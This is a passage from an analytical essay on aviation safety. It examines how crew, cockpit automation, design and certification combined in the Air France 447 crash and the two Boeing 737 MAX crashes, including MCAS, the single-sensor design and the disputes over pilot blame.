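The two sidesticks of an A330 move independently, and one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his. When the monitoring pilot asked his colleague to descend, he could read the altitude and the angle of the nose, but nothing in front of him showed whether the other stick was forward or back. In an aircraft with linked control columns, his own column would have moved towards him as his colleague pulled back.

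The A330 shows fault messages on a central display with room for seven lines. That night the messages listed consequences of the lost speeds, such as the autopilot being off, but not the cause or a procedure to follow. The crew had to work out for themselves that they needed the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The procedure is essentially to switch off the remaining automatic systems and hold a fixed nose angle and thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe whatever the speed displays show. The monitoring pilot instead spent several seconds reading messages aloud in no clear order. Because the display worked as designed, this was a coordination failure in the strict sense.

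The stall warning depends on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work. To prevent false alarms, the computers treat the sensors' readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound. Flight 447 was moving through the air much faster than that, but the air was coming from below, so the forward-facing probes registered very little of it. As a result, the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds became valid and the warning came back, which could have made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

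The warning stopped because the computers discarded the angle when the measured speed was low, not because the angle was too extreme, as Elish writes. Elish also writes that the warning returned every time a pilot lowered the nose, but the pattern was less regular. BEA counted ten further activations after 02:11:45 and linked two of them to nose-up movements of the stick. The crew could not have learned a simple rule from this pattern.

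The iced probes had also cut short the first two warnings. The angle at which the warning sounds depends on the aircraft's speed, and the falsely low speeds raised that angle to about 10 degrees. BEA calculated that with correct speeds the second warning would have lasted about two seconds longer and then sounded again for another two. The crew heard only two fragments, which they could easily have taken for a false alarm.

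The flight director may also have misled the flying pilot. Its crossed bars show a pilot which way to steer. They vanished when the airspeed readings failed, but reappeared several times because nobody had switched them off. BEA calculated that the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute for ten seconds from 02:10:26, and later one of 1,400 feet a minute, so a pilot following them would have kept the nose up.

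It is uncertain why the flying pilot pulled back. NASA's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012) states that his speed display was rising towards the aircraft's limit. The recorder shows the speed on the left display falling, but it did not store the speed on the right display, which was his. But BEA calculated that when a probe cleared, around the time of the long stall warning, an arrow predicting the speed ten seconds ahead could have shown a strong acceleration. Pilots also learn to fear flying too fast about as much as stalling, although modern airliners tolerate excess speed much better than older ones did. A pilot who believed he was going too fast would have had a reason to raise the nose and distrust the stall warning.

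### Known faults in the probes

Airlines, Airbus and regulators already knew that probes of this kind could ice up. BTW Media reports that BEA documented nine speed-loss events at Air France alone between May 2008 and March 2009. According to The Daily Beast, the European Aviation Safety Agency had judged such incidents "hazardous", but in 2008 the agency, Air France and Airbus were still arguing about what to do. The same article quotes Louis Jobard, an Air France pilot and union spokesman, as saying that the probes' safety standards date from the 1960s and did not anticipate the conditions in which modern jets fly. Jobard was not neutral, because pilots' unions were in dispute with Airbus over the blame. Airbus had begun to replace the probes on the A330 before the crash, as Elish notes, but the aircraft used for flight 447 still had the old ones. In 2026 a court found that Airbus had underestimated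 the problem, according to Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict*.

BEA examined thirteen earlier cases, from five airlines, in which an A330 or A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. In every case the autopilot disconnected without any action by the crew, and in nine the stall warning sounded. As far as BEA could tell from the recordings and the crews' accounts, none of the thirteen crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not recognise that the readings were unreliable. But none of them lost control, and apart from deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The longest continuous loss of reliable readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, whereas the left-hand display on flight 447 was wrong for 29 seconds.

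These cases could have warned the industry that the probes were unreliable in certain clouds and that crews did not use the procedure meant to make this harmless.

### The causes BEA gave

BEA attributed the accident to a succession of six events. The first was the disagreement between the measured speeds, which led to the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The other five concern the crew:

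- inappropriate control inputs that destabilised the flight path;
- no connection made between the lost speeds and the right procedure;
- late recognition of the deviation by the monitoring pilot, and too weak a correction by the flying pilot;
- failure to recognise that a stall was approaching, and no immediate reaction to it;
- failure to diagnose the stall, and so no attempt at a recovery that could have worked.

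BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, likewise said in remarks published by Flight Safety Foundation that the accident began with ice in the probes but came "above all" from the aircraft leaving its safe limits "through the crew losing situation awareness".

The list is an event chain, and it has the weakness that Leveson finds in all of them. It starts at 02:10, although it could equally have started with the undecided argument over the probes in 2008. The body of the report goes well beyond the list. BEA formed a working group on human factors, which started from the idea that any accident reveals a failure in the provisions meant to prevent it. Those provisions include assumptions about what a crew will do. The group set out what has to be true before anyone can reasonably expect pilots to deal with a sudden fault:

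1. The signs are striking enough to pull the crew away from what they are doing.
2. The signs are credible and relevant.
3. The crew can quickly tell from them which action or procedure applies.
4. The crew have practised the first actions until they are automatic.
5. Nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action.

Flight 447 clearly met the first condition, since the autopilot alarm was hard to miss, but it did badly on the rest. The first stall warnings were incomplete, the messages did not name a procedure, and the flight director was indicating a climb. Each of the three pilots had done one simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. The captain had done another in 1997 at his previous airline, but the Air France courses that all three had taken for the smaller A320 did not include one.

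BEA addressed 41 recommendations to regulators and other authorities, on subjects including training, simulators, cockpit design, the captain's relief and the oversight of airlines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* described the report as harsher on the air safety establishment than expected, because it found that inspectors had checked Air France less than its smaller rivals. The six causes leave out most of this.

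### Fifteen failed transactions

Salmon, Walker and Stanton objected to conclusions like Troadec's. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016), they reanalysed the crash to show that the whole system of crew, cockpit and aircraft had lost situation awareness, not just the crew. They divided the events into three phases: from when the aircraft entered the storm zone until the autopilot disconnected, from then until the captain returned, and from his return until the impact.

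For each phase they built a network of the concepts involved. If a sentence in the BEA report said that the flying pilot had briefed his colleague on turbulence and flight level, "briefing", "turbulence" and "flight level" became connected points in the network. They also listed missing concepts, meaning information that, according to the report, the crew or the cockpit systems should have had but did not. For example, they took three missing concepts from a passage stating that the monitoring pilot was not necessarily aware of his colleague's strong nose-up inputs, of how close they were to the limit of safe flight, or of the change to alternate law.

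One analyst drew the first networks, a second helped refine them, and a third then worked through the report independently. The third analyst's results matched theirs for 91% of the concepts in the networks and 75% of the missing concepts. Salmon and colleagues used the finished networks to list the failed transactions, which they sorted into the four kinds of failure that Überlingen also illustrates. They derived these categories from this and earlier analyses, and wrote that the categories still needed testing.

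| Phase | What should have passed | Between | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flying pilot's worry about the storm zone | Flying pilot, captain | Absent |
| 1 | The risk of losing the speeds to ice crystals | Both copilots | Absent |
| 1 | Who does what while the captain rests | All three pilots | Absent |
| 1 | Instructions for crossing the storm zone | All three pilots | Absent |
| 1 | The fact that the probes had frozen | Probes, displays, copilots | Absent |
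| 1 | The airspeed | Probes, cockpit systems | Inappropriate |
| 2 | The reason the autopilot disconnected | Message display, copilots | Absent |
| 2 | A useful account of the faults | Message display, copilots | Inappropriate |
| 2 | The action or procedure required | Message display, copilots | Absent |
| 2 | What the flying pilot was trying to do | Both copilots | Absent |
| 2 | The flying pilot's stick movements | Copilots, sidesticks | Absent |
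| 2 | The stall warning | Warning, copilots | Misunderstood |
| 3 | Discussion of the stall warning | All three pilots | Absent |
| 3 | What had happened so far | All three pilots | Incomplete |
| 3 | The stall warning | Warning, copilots | Misunderstood |

The emergency began when the probes passed a false airspeed to the cockpit systems and the autopilot disconnected. No human took part in that transaction. Of the other fourteen failed transactions, seven were failures of colleagues to tell each other things, and seven involved both people and equipment. This supports the claim that the trouble was not confined to the pilots' thinking.

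The incomplete transaction in the third phase is the most instructive. When the captain came back, the copilots told him that they had lost control and did not understand why, but they did not tell him what the flying pilot had been doing with his stick. In Salmon and colleagues' account, he learned this only at 02:13:40, when the flying pilot said that he had had the stick back the whole time. By then the captain had been in the cockpit for about two minutes, and the impact was 48 seconds away. The network shows that he lacked the one fact that would have made the stall easy to diagnose, and that either a colleague or a better sidestick could have supplied it. A list of individual errors would probably record that he failed to diagnose the stall. Salmon and colleagues recommend that pilots announce their inputs and that each stick give feedback about the other.

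The study has several limits, some of them acknowledged in the paper. It rests almost entirely on BEA's report and a translated transcript, and nobody from the investigation checked the result, so it reorganizes BEA's findings without confirming them. If BEA was wrong about what a pilot had noticed, the networks are wrong too. The entry for alternate law shows how uncertain such judgments are. The change of law is listed among the missing concepts for the second phase, yet the monitoring pilot had mentioned alternate law aloud eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The information was therefore not simply missing, though he may not have grasped what it meant, or his colleague may not have taken it in.

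The agreement figures also exclude the connections between concepts, because the analysts did not compare the lines they had drawn. Connections were the weak point in Hulme and colleagues' later tests of AcciMap. The lower figure, 75%, is for the missing concepts, on which most of the argument depends.

Ten of the fifteen failures are things that were missing, so Dekker's complaint about hindsight could apply to the list. Salmon and colleagues also include an alert to air traffic control among the missing concepts, because the aircraft's attempts to set up a data connection with the control centre in Dakar had failed. They argue that with a connection, the loss of altitude would have triggered an alert on a controller's screen. BEA simulated this and found that the system would have sent a message about the change of altitude at 02:10, but would not have warned that the aircraft had left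 its assigned altitude until 02:17, more than two minutes after the crash. The connection might have started the search sooner, but it seems unlikely that it could have saved the flight.

### Two pilots and a computer on one control

Information networks don't show who had the authority to do what, or who was actually doing it. Leveson's method, CAST, puts these questions first, and the facts BEA reported are suited to it.

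On Air France 447, the constraint that failed was keeping the angle of attack below the stall angle. In normal law, the computers enforced this limit. When they stopped, the pilots had to enforce it, just as the feedback they needed became unreliable. They had no display of the angle of attack. They had an intermittent stall warning and a mark on the speed scale that disappears when the computers reject the speed readings.

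Several controllers also shared control of the aircraft's pitch. Both copilots had working sidesticks, the computers adjusted the stabiliser in response to the sticks, and the flight director suggested a path. Leveson, following Leplat, calls this an overlap area. At 02:11:37 the copilot on the left took control, and the flying pilot on the right took it back within seconds without announcing it. The captain had not set out the copilots' roles before leaving the cockpit, so it was unclear whether the more experienced man on the left was entitled to insist. His requests to descend were correct, and he made them before the long stall warning began.

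At the next level up, Air France had split Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed into emergency actions to perform from memory if the flight was in danger and a checklist to use if it was not. A crew that judged the situation safe and went straight to the checklist would find no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. That is a weakness in the control structure, whether or not it affected this crew, who used neither part.

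An arrangement like this connects the sidesticks, the captain's briefing and the airline's manual as parts of one problem, how control of the aircraft's pitch was shared. The BEA treats them in separate chapters. The arrangement adds no new facts.

### How safe operation wears away skill

Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, management researchers at the University of Edinburgh, looked at a longer period than the four minutes. Their *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (2017) builds on William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun's idea, developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, that every organisation has limits on what it can do with its current capabilities and fails when it exceeds them. These limits can be internal, such as how much people can take in at once, or external, such as the laws of physics or a regulator's rules.

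Cockpit automation extends what a crew can do by relieving them of work, and limits what they can do by preventing dangerous manoeuvres. But pilots whom the computers always keep well inside the safe range, year after year, never learn how the aircraft behaves at the edge of it. If the protection suddenly disappears, the crew find themselves in conditions it had always kept them out of, with little time to learn. On flight 447, a minor failure, the temporary loss of airspeed readings, set off a series of others, some human and some technical.

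Oliver and colleagues connect this to what safety researchers call the paradox of almost totally safe systems, in which the measures that make a system safe in ordinary conditions can leave it vulnerable in unusual ones. They note that most types of aviation accident had become rarer, but accidents from loss of control had not. They cite International Air Transport Association figures showing that loss of control accounted for 43% of deaths in commercial aviation between 2010 and 2014. This argument extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills from the individual operator to the organisation, which creates the conditions for skills to fade while its safety record improves.

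The pilots' logs are consistent with this. In the six months before the accident, the flying pilot had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. The monitoring pilot, who also had a desk job in the airline's operations centre, had made 9 landings and 11 take-offs. On long flights, the autopilot does most of the flying in between. But a single crash cannot show that lack of practice was decisive. The thirteen earlier crews flew the same family of highly automated aircraft and kept control. The captain, who had qualified on more than a dozen types and had worked as an instructor, did not recognise the stall either, though he entered the cockpit only about three seconds before the long stall warning stopped.

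In *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), a summary of their study, Oliver and colleagues observe that Airbus's designers had apparently never imagined a crew that could not tell it was in a prolonged stall. The 60-knot rule is consistent with this, since it is a sensible way to prevent false alarms if nobody expects an aircraft to stay stalled for minutes while its probes register almost no speed.

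### What remains of the pilots' errors

The flying pilot's actions remain part of the explanation in all of these analyses. BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 02:10 without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side with little change in pitch or altitude. The turbulence was light and soon eased. He raised the nose when nothing required it and kept raising it through most of a 54-second stall warning, and the speed displays were correct for much of that warning. The monitoring pilot saw the climb early and asked for a descent, but when he took control, he did not keep it. Neither copilot started the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

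To judge how much of this was particular to these men, BEA's working group proposed asking whether another crew in their place would have responded in the same way. Another crew would probably have missed the procedure, since other crews had missed it too. The same is at least partly true of the disregarded stall warning. In statements from seventeen similar events that BEA compared, many crews had found the warning surprising and tended to consider it inconsistent with the situation. Crews may disregard such a warning because, according to research on attention, people under a heavy workload can fail to take in an alarm, especially a rare one that conflicts with what they see.

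The answer is probably no for the sustained climb. The closest precedent is a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. At least two of its probes iced up, the autopilot disconnected and both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. Each time, the pilots pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet over the four minutes it lasted. The TAM crew made the same first mistake as the crew of Air France 447, in the same kind of aircraft, but survived because they acted on the warning.

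## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design that relied on pilots' reactions

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a failed sensor made the automation intervene, whereas on Air France 447 sensor failures had made it disconnect. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had accepted a design that relied on a single sensor because it expected pilots to correct any unwanted movement within seconds.

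### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, gives two reasons why this mattered. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the NG that pilots could switch without simulator training.

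Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds. At MCAS's normal rate of 0.27 degrees a second, a full activation took a little over nine seconds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without correction would take it to its limit.

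Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. In a real approach to a stall, the nose would drop, the reading would fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to where it had been. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS could keep restarting after each interruption.

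The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but on any given flight MCAS used only the one connected to the active flight control computer. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop any electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the control column, but MCAS disabled this safeguard while it was operating. The remaining defence was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots. These disconnected the electric trim, so the crew had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

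### What Boeing told pilots

Neither the flight crew manual nor the training for the MAX described MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, that the manual omit it. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. The FAA agreed. In the same month, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

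Lion Air's pilots also lacked an "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which they had reason to expect because the certified design included it. The alert was meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for a later software update.

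### Lion Air 610

The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta at 06:20 local time, the captain's stick shaker began to rattle his control column, warning of a stall, and it continued for most of the flight. Messages showed the crew that the left and right airspeed readings disagreed, and then that the altitude readings did too. The first officer asked the captain whether he intended to return to the airport, but the captain did not answer.

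When the flaps came up, about two minutes after take-off, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed back and had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes. Then the flaps went up a second time, with no recorded discussion. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time with the trim switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

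The first officer was meanwhile looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He began reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for its opening steps. One step required the crew to compare the airspeeds while the aircraft was trimmed and stable, which MCAS made impossible. After the crew reported a flight control problem, the controller gave the flight eight heading changes. The crew had not declared an emergency, and the controller did not treat the problem as one.

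At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention how much he had been trimming. MCAS then ran for eight seconds, and the first officer countered only a little of it. After further activations, he was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft still descended. It crashed soon afterwards.

Like the autopilot on the hypothetical ferry, the captain had for six minutes corrected the problem so effectively that the first officer could not see how bad it was. KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing. He may have been too busy, unaware of how much he was trimming, or confident that the first officer would feel the need to trim.

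### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to set the cutout switches and leave them set. The Ethiopian crew therefore had guidance that the Lion Air crew had lacked, at least on paper.

Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the stick shaker started. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after 33 seconds. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain made one brief correction. When MCAS activated again, he fully countered it, but the effect of the first activation remained.

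The crew then set the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser far out of position. The captain had to pull with about 80 pounds of force to stay level, and the crew could not trim with the hand wheel. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had probably moved the switches back. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

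### The pilot as a component

The law requires a manufacturer to show that the failure of a system will not endanger an aircraft beyond an acceptable level. Boeing's engineers started with a functional hazard assessment, in which they rated the effects of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. They rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, meaning that it could reduce control or backup, or add to the crew's work.

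That rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing told the NTSB that, based on FAA guidance, it had assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away the force on the control column and follow any memorised procedure. The NTSB gives no figure for "immediately", but KNKT puts the assumed response time at three seconds.

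The rating then shaped the design:

1. If pilots react in time, an unwanted activation is no worse than major.
2. For a major failure, the rules accept a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour and do not require the detailed analyses of single faults and combinations that a hazardous one does.
3. One sensor is reliable enough to meet that limit.
4. With one sensor, only the pilots can stop a false reading from putting the aircraft into a dive.

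So the assumption about pilots justified leaving out the second sensor, which would have made their reaction much less important. KNKT argued that the failure should have counted as hazardous, for which the limit is one in ten million. It made a rough check. About 250 MAX aircraft had each flown some 2,000 hours with two sensors:

250 × 2,000 × 2 = 1,000,000 sensor-hours

One failure in a million hours is a tenth of the rate allowed for a major failure, but ten times the rate allowed for a hazardous one. An estimate from one failure is weak, however. Boeing's longer record for the 737 had 25 stick-shaker activations, most of them caused by these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in ten million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure. The severity of the failure is therefore a stronger argument for a second sensor than its frequency.

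The simulator tests could not expose the weakness in the assumption. Boeing's test pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn as the stabiliser moved by itself. But the tests did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no messages about airspeed and altitude. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than one, because they expected a pilot to trim each one away. It is unclear whether anyone tested the full 2.5 degrees. KNKT states in its analysis that nobody did, but its summary of Boeing's evaluations includes a low-speed test to full authority, rated minor.

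KNKT compared the assumptions with the flight recordings from Lion Air 610 and the same aircraft's previous flight. The Ethiopian recordings add a third case.

| Assumption | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| Pilots recognise the problem readily | One crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and Lion Air 610's crew never identified it |
| Pilots promptly trim away the force | Lion Air 610's captain pulled back within two seconds but first used the trim after ten |
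| The column alone is enough to keep control | A pull of 103 pounds did not stop Lion Air 610's descent |
| Pilots follow the memorised procedure | Ethiopian 302's crew used the cutout switches, with the stabiliser already far out of position |

The second row shows that the Lion Air captain reacted faster than Boeing had assumed, but he used the column, because it felt heavy and he knew nothing of MCAS. The memorised procedure was for a "runaway" stabiliser, which normally moves without stopping, but MCAS moved the stabiliser, paused and started again. The noise of the stick shaker may also have covered the sound of the trim wheel.

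Boeing had some evidence that three seconds was optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the test. The report draws on an 18-month investigation and some 600,000 pages of records.

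Boeing told flight test staff at its regulator, the FAA, about the larger MCAS limit but did not update the safety analysis of the stabiliser. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known of the change. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee's staff concluded that the regulations are at fault if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months.

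### The contributing factors in the Indonesian report

KNKT did not name a single cause. It listed nine contributing factors:

- Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response followed industry guidelines but were wrong.
- Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alerts in the cockpit, made a single sensor seem acceptable.
- The single sensor left MCAS vulnerable to one false reading.
- Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS.
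- The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work.
- A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
- The test after its installation did not reveal the error, and KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done the test properly.
- The crew of the previous flight did not record the stick shaker or their use of the runaway stabiliser procedure.
- The accident crew did not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls effectively, because of the difficulty of the situation and weaknesses in handling, checklists and communication that had already appeared in their training.

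The first five concern design and certification, but others concern the pilots and a repair shop, Xtra Aerospace in Florida. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out.

### The same fault on the evening before

Lion Air 610 can be compared with a nearly identical flight, which is rare in accident research. On the evening of 28 October, the day before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. They did not know about MCAS either, but they landed safely.

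Before departure, the engineer had told that captain about the earlier instrument faults and the new left sensor. When the stick shaker started, the captain gave control to the first officer, compared the displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own were wrong. When he looked down to find the handbook, an off-duty first officer sitting behind them warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain then noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and used the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he left it off. The off-duty pilot is often credited with saving the flight, but in KNKT's account it was the captain who recognised the runaway stabiliser.

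One would expect this result if the outcome depended on information and how the crew shared it. Even so, MCAS activated 12 times before a crew with a briefing, a good set of displays and an extra observer found the answer, which is stronger evidence against the three-second assumption than against the pilots of the next flight.

What the crew had learned did not reach anyone who could use it. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and one warning light. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser and the cutout switches, which someone had returned to their normal position. Working from that entry, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the air pressure lines, omitted a leak test and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting steps for the recorded faults did not include checking the sensor's values, so he would not have found the cause even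 if he had followed them perfectly.

The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which did mention the trim "running to the wrong direction". The safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30 the next morning, about two hours after the crash. The captain sent the same text to a duty manager, who took it for an everyday fault. The cockpit recording of flight 610 did not capture the new crew discussing the previous fault before take-off, so they may not have known about even the incomplete log entry.

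Salmon, Walker and Stanton would call the log entry an incomplete transaction, and the term fits, but it was people who left information out. Airline rules and Indonesian regulations required the captain to report every known defect. He also flew on for about an hour and a half with the stick shaker active, whereas most crews in Boeing's records of such events turned back or diverted. According to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

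KNKT traced the captain's incomplete entry to his incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. He had never heard of the system involved, so he could not name it in the log. An AOA DISAGREE message would probably have been logged and led the engineer to the sensor. However, the two flights differed in their pilots, their briefings and the number of people in the cockpit, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. The training records of flight 610's first officer also showed earlier difficulty with handling the aircraft.

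### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as repetitive nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading. The contributing factors also concerned MCAS. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737 8* (2022) reported that Ethiopia's transport minister said MCAS had pitched the nose down until the pilot lost control.

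The American and French investigators who had taken part agreed with the report about MCAS but objected that it left out the crew's performance. International rules allowed them to ask Ethiopia to append their comments. Ethiopia did not include the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing them itself. It argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time.

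France's BEA concentrated on the minutes before MCAS first activated. The crew had not applied the stall warning procedure or the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when the stall procedure called for it to be off. Nobody reduced thrust, and the excess speed later combined with the remaining nose-down trim to raise the forces on the column and hand wheel until the crew could not manage them. BEA also regretted that Ethiopia had removed passages from the published cockpit transcript that showed the difficulties of the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience.

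The parties also disagreed about the sensor. The Ethiopian minister said it had failed, while BEA considered the only possible explanation to be an impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird.

All the investigators came from countries with a stake in the outcome. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing designed the aircraft. But the NTSB had criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019, so its objections are hard to dismiss as a defence of the company.

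An analysis that omits the crew is not system-level, because in CAST's terms the crew is part of the control structure. It also hides whatever shaped the crew's actions. BEA complained partly that nobody had analysed how the airline trained its pilots. Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the new information about MCAS through an electronic document system, without checking that pilots had read or understood it. An investigator can find this blunt-end failure only by asking what the pilots knew.

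The five contributing factors BEA proposed have the opposite weakness, because four are things the crew did or failed to do and the fifth concerns the airline. Adding them to the report without the explanation BEA asked for would produce another list of crew failures, like the one that ended BEA's report on Air France 447.

The two sides could also both be right about whether the aircraft was recoverable, because the answer depends on which point in the flight they mean. The earlier Lion Air crew had shown that pilots could survive an MCAS failure. But by the time the Ethiopian crew set the cutout switches, the aircraft was flying fast and badly out of trim, and the ordinary procedure no longer gave them control.

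### The public argument about the pilots

Long before the final reports, Boeing and a senior congressman placed much of the responsibility on the crews. In November 2018, after Indonesia's preliminary report, Boeing pointed out that the earlier crew had used the runaway stabiliser procedure and that the report did not say whether the accident crew had. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told reporters that in some cases pilots had not completely followed procedures. At a congressional hearing the next month, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, said pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

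William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, made the fullest case for blaming the pilots in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, a *New York Times Magazine* article of September 2019. He argued that the decisive failure was poor airmanship, in an industry that had grown faster than its supply of capable pilots. In his view, better pilots would have recognised a trim problem, slowed down and switched the trim off.

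Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, replied in a letter to the magazine. He had experienced the failure in a simulator and wrote that it did not look like a classic runaway stabiliser, because the false airspeed and altitude warnings came first and masked it. He also wrote that it was wrong to blame the crews for failing to overcome a deadly design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later titled a section of its report "The Pilot Response Blame Game".

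Langewiesche is partly right. The evening crew did find the switches, and both KNKT and BEA documented weak performance by the accident crews. But his conclusion does not follow from these facts. Federal rules require that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill, so an aircraft that needs above-average pilots to survive one bad sensor has failed the standard, however poor the pilots were. The NTSB observed that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. No one could test Graves's claim about American training, because no American crew had faced the failure.

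### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, to do the same for other airliners, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also called for validated methods of checking how pilots respond, rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods, and systems that show a crew which action to take first when several alarms sound. It cited Air France 447 as an earlier case of the same difficulty with multiple alarms.

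The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and a pilot can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots must train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers, including Boeing. Under the Act, the FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until the FAA itself has reviewed and validated the feature's underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This directly addresses the weak step in the MCAS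 assessment, but its value depends on how well the FAA can test those assumptions. Separate criminal cases against Boeing and its former chief technical pilot concerned what the company had told the FAA.

Congress has already relaxed one part of the Act. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which helps a crew sort out several warnings at once. The 737 has no such system, and Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Congress exempted them that month, but in return required more safeguards across the MAX fleet, including a further check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

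The FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments in August 2024. Manufacturers must now limit the risk from hidden faults that leave an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe.

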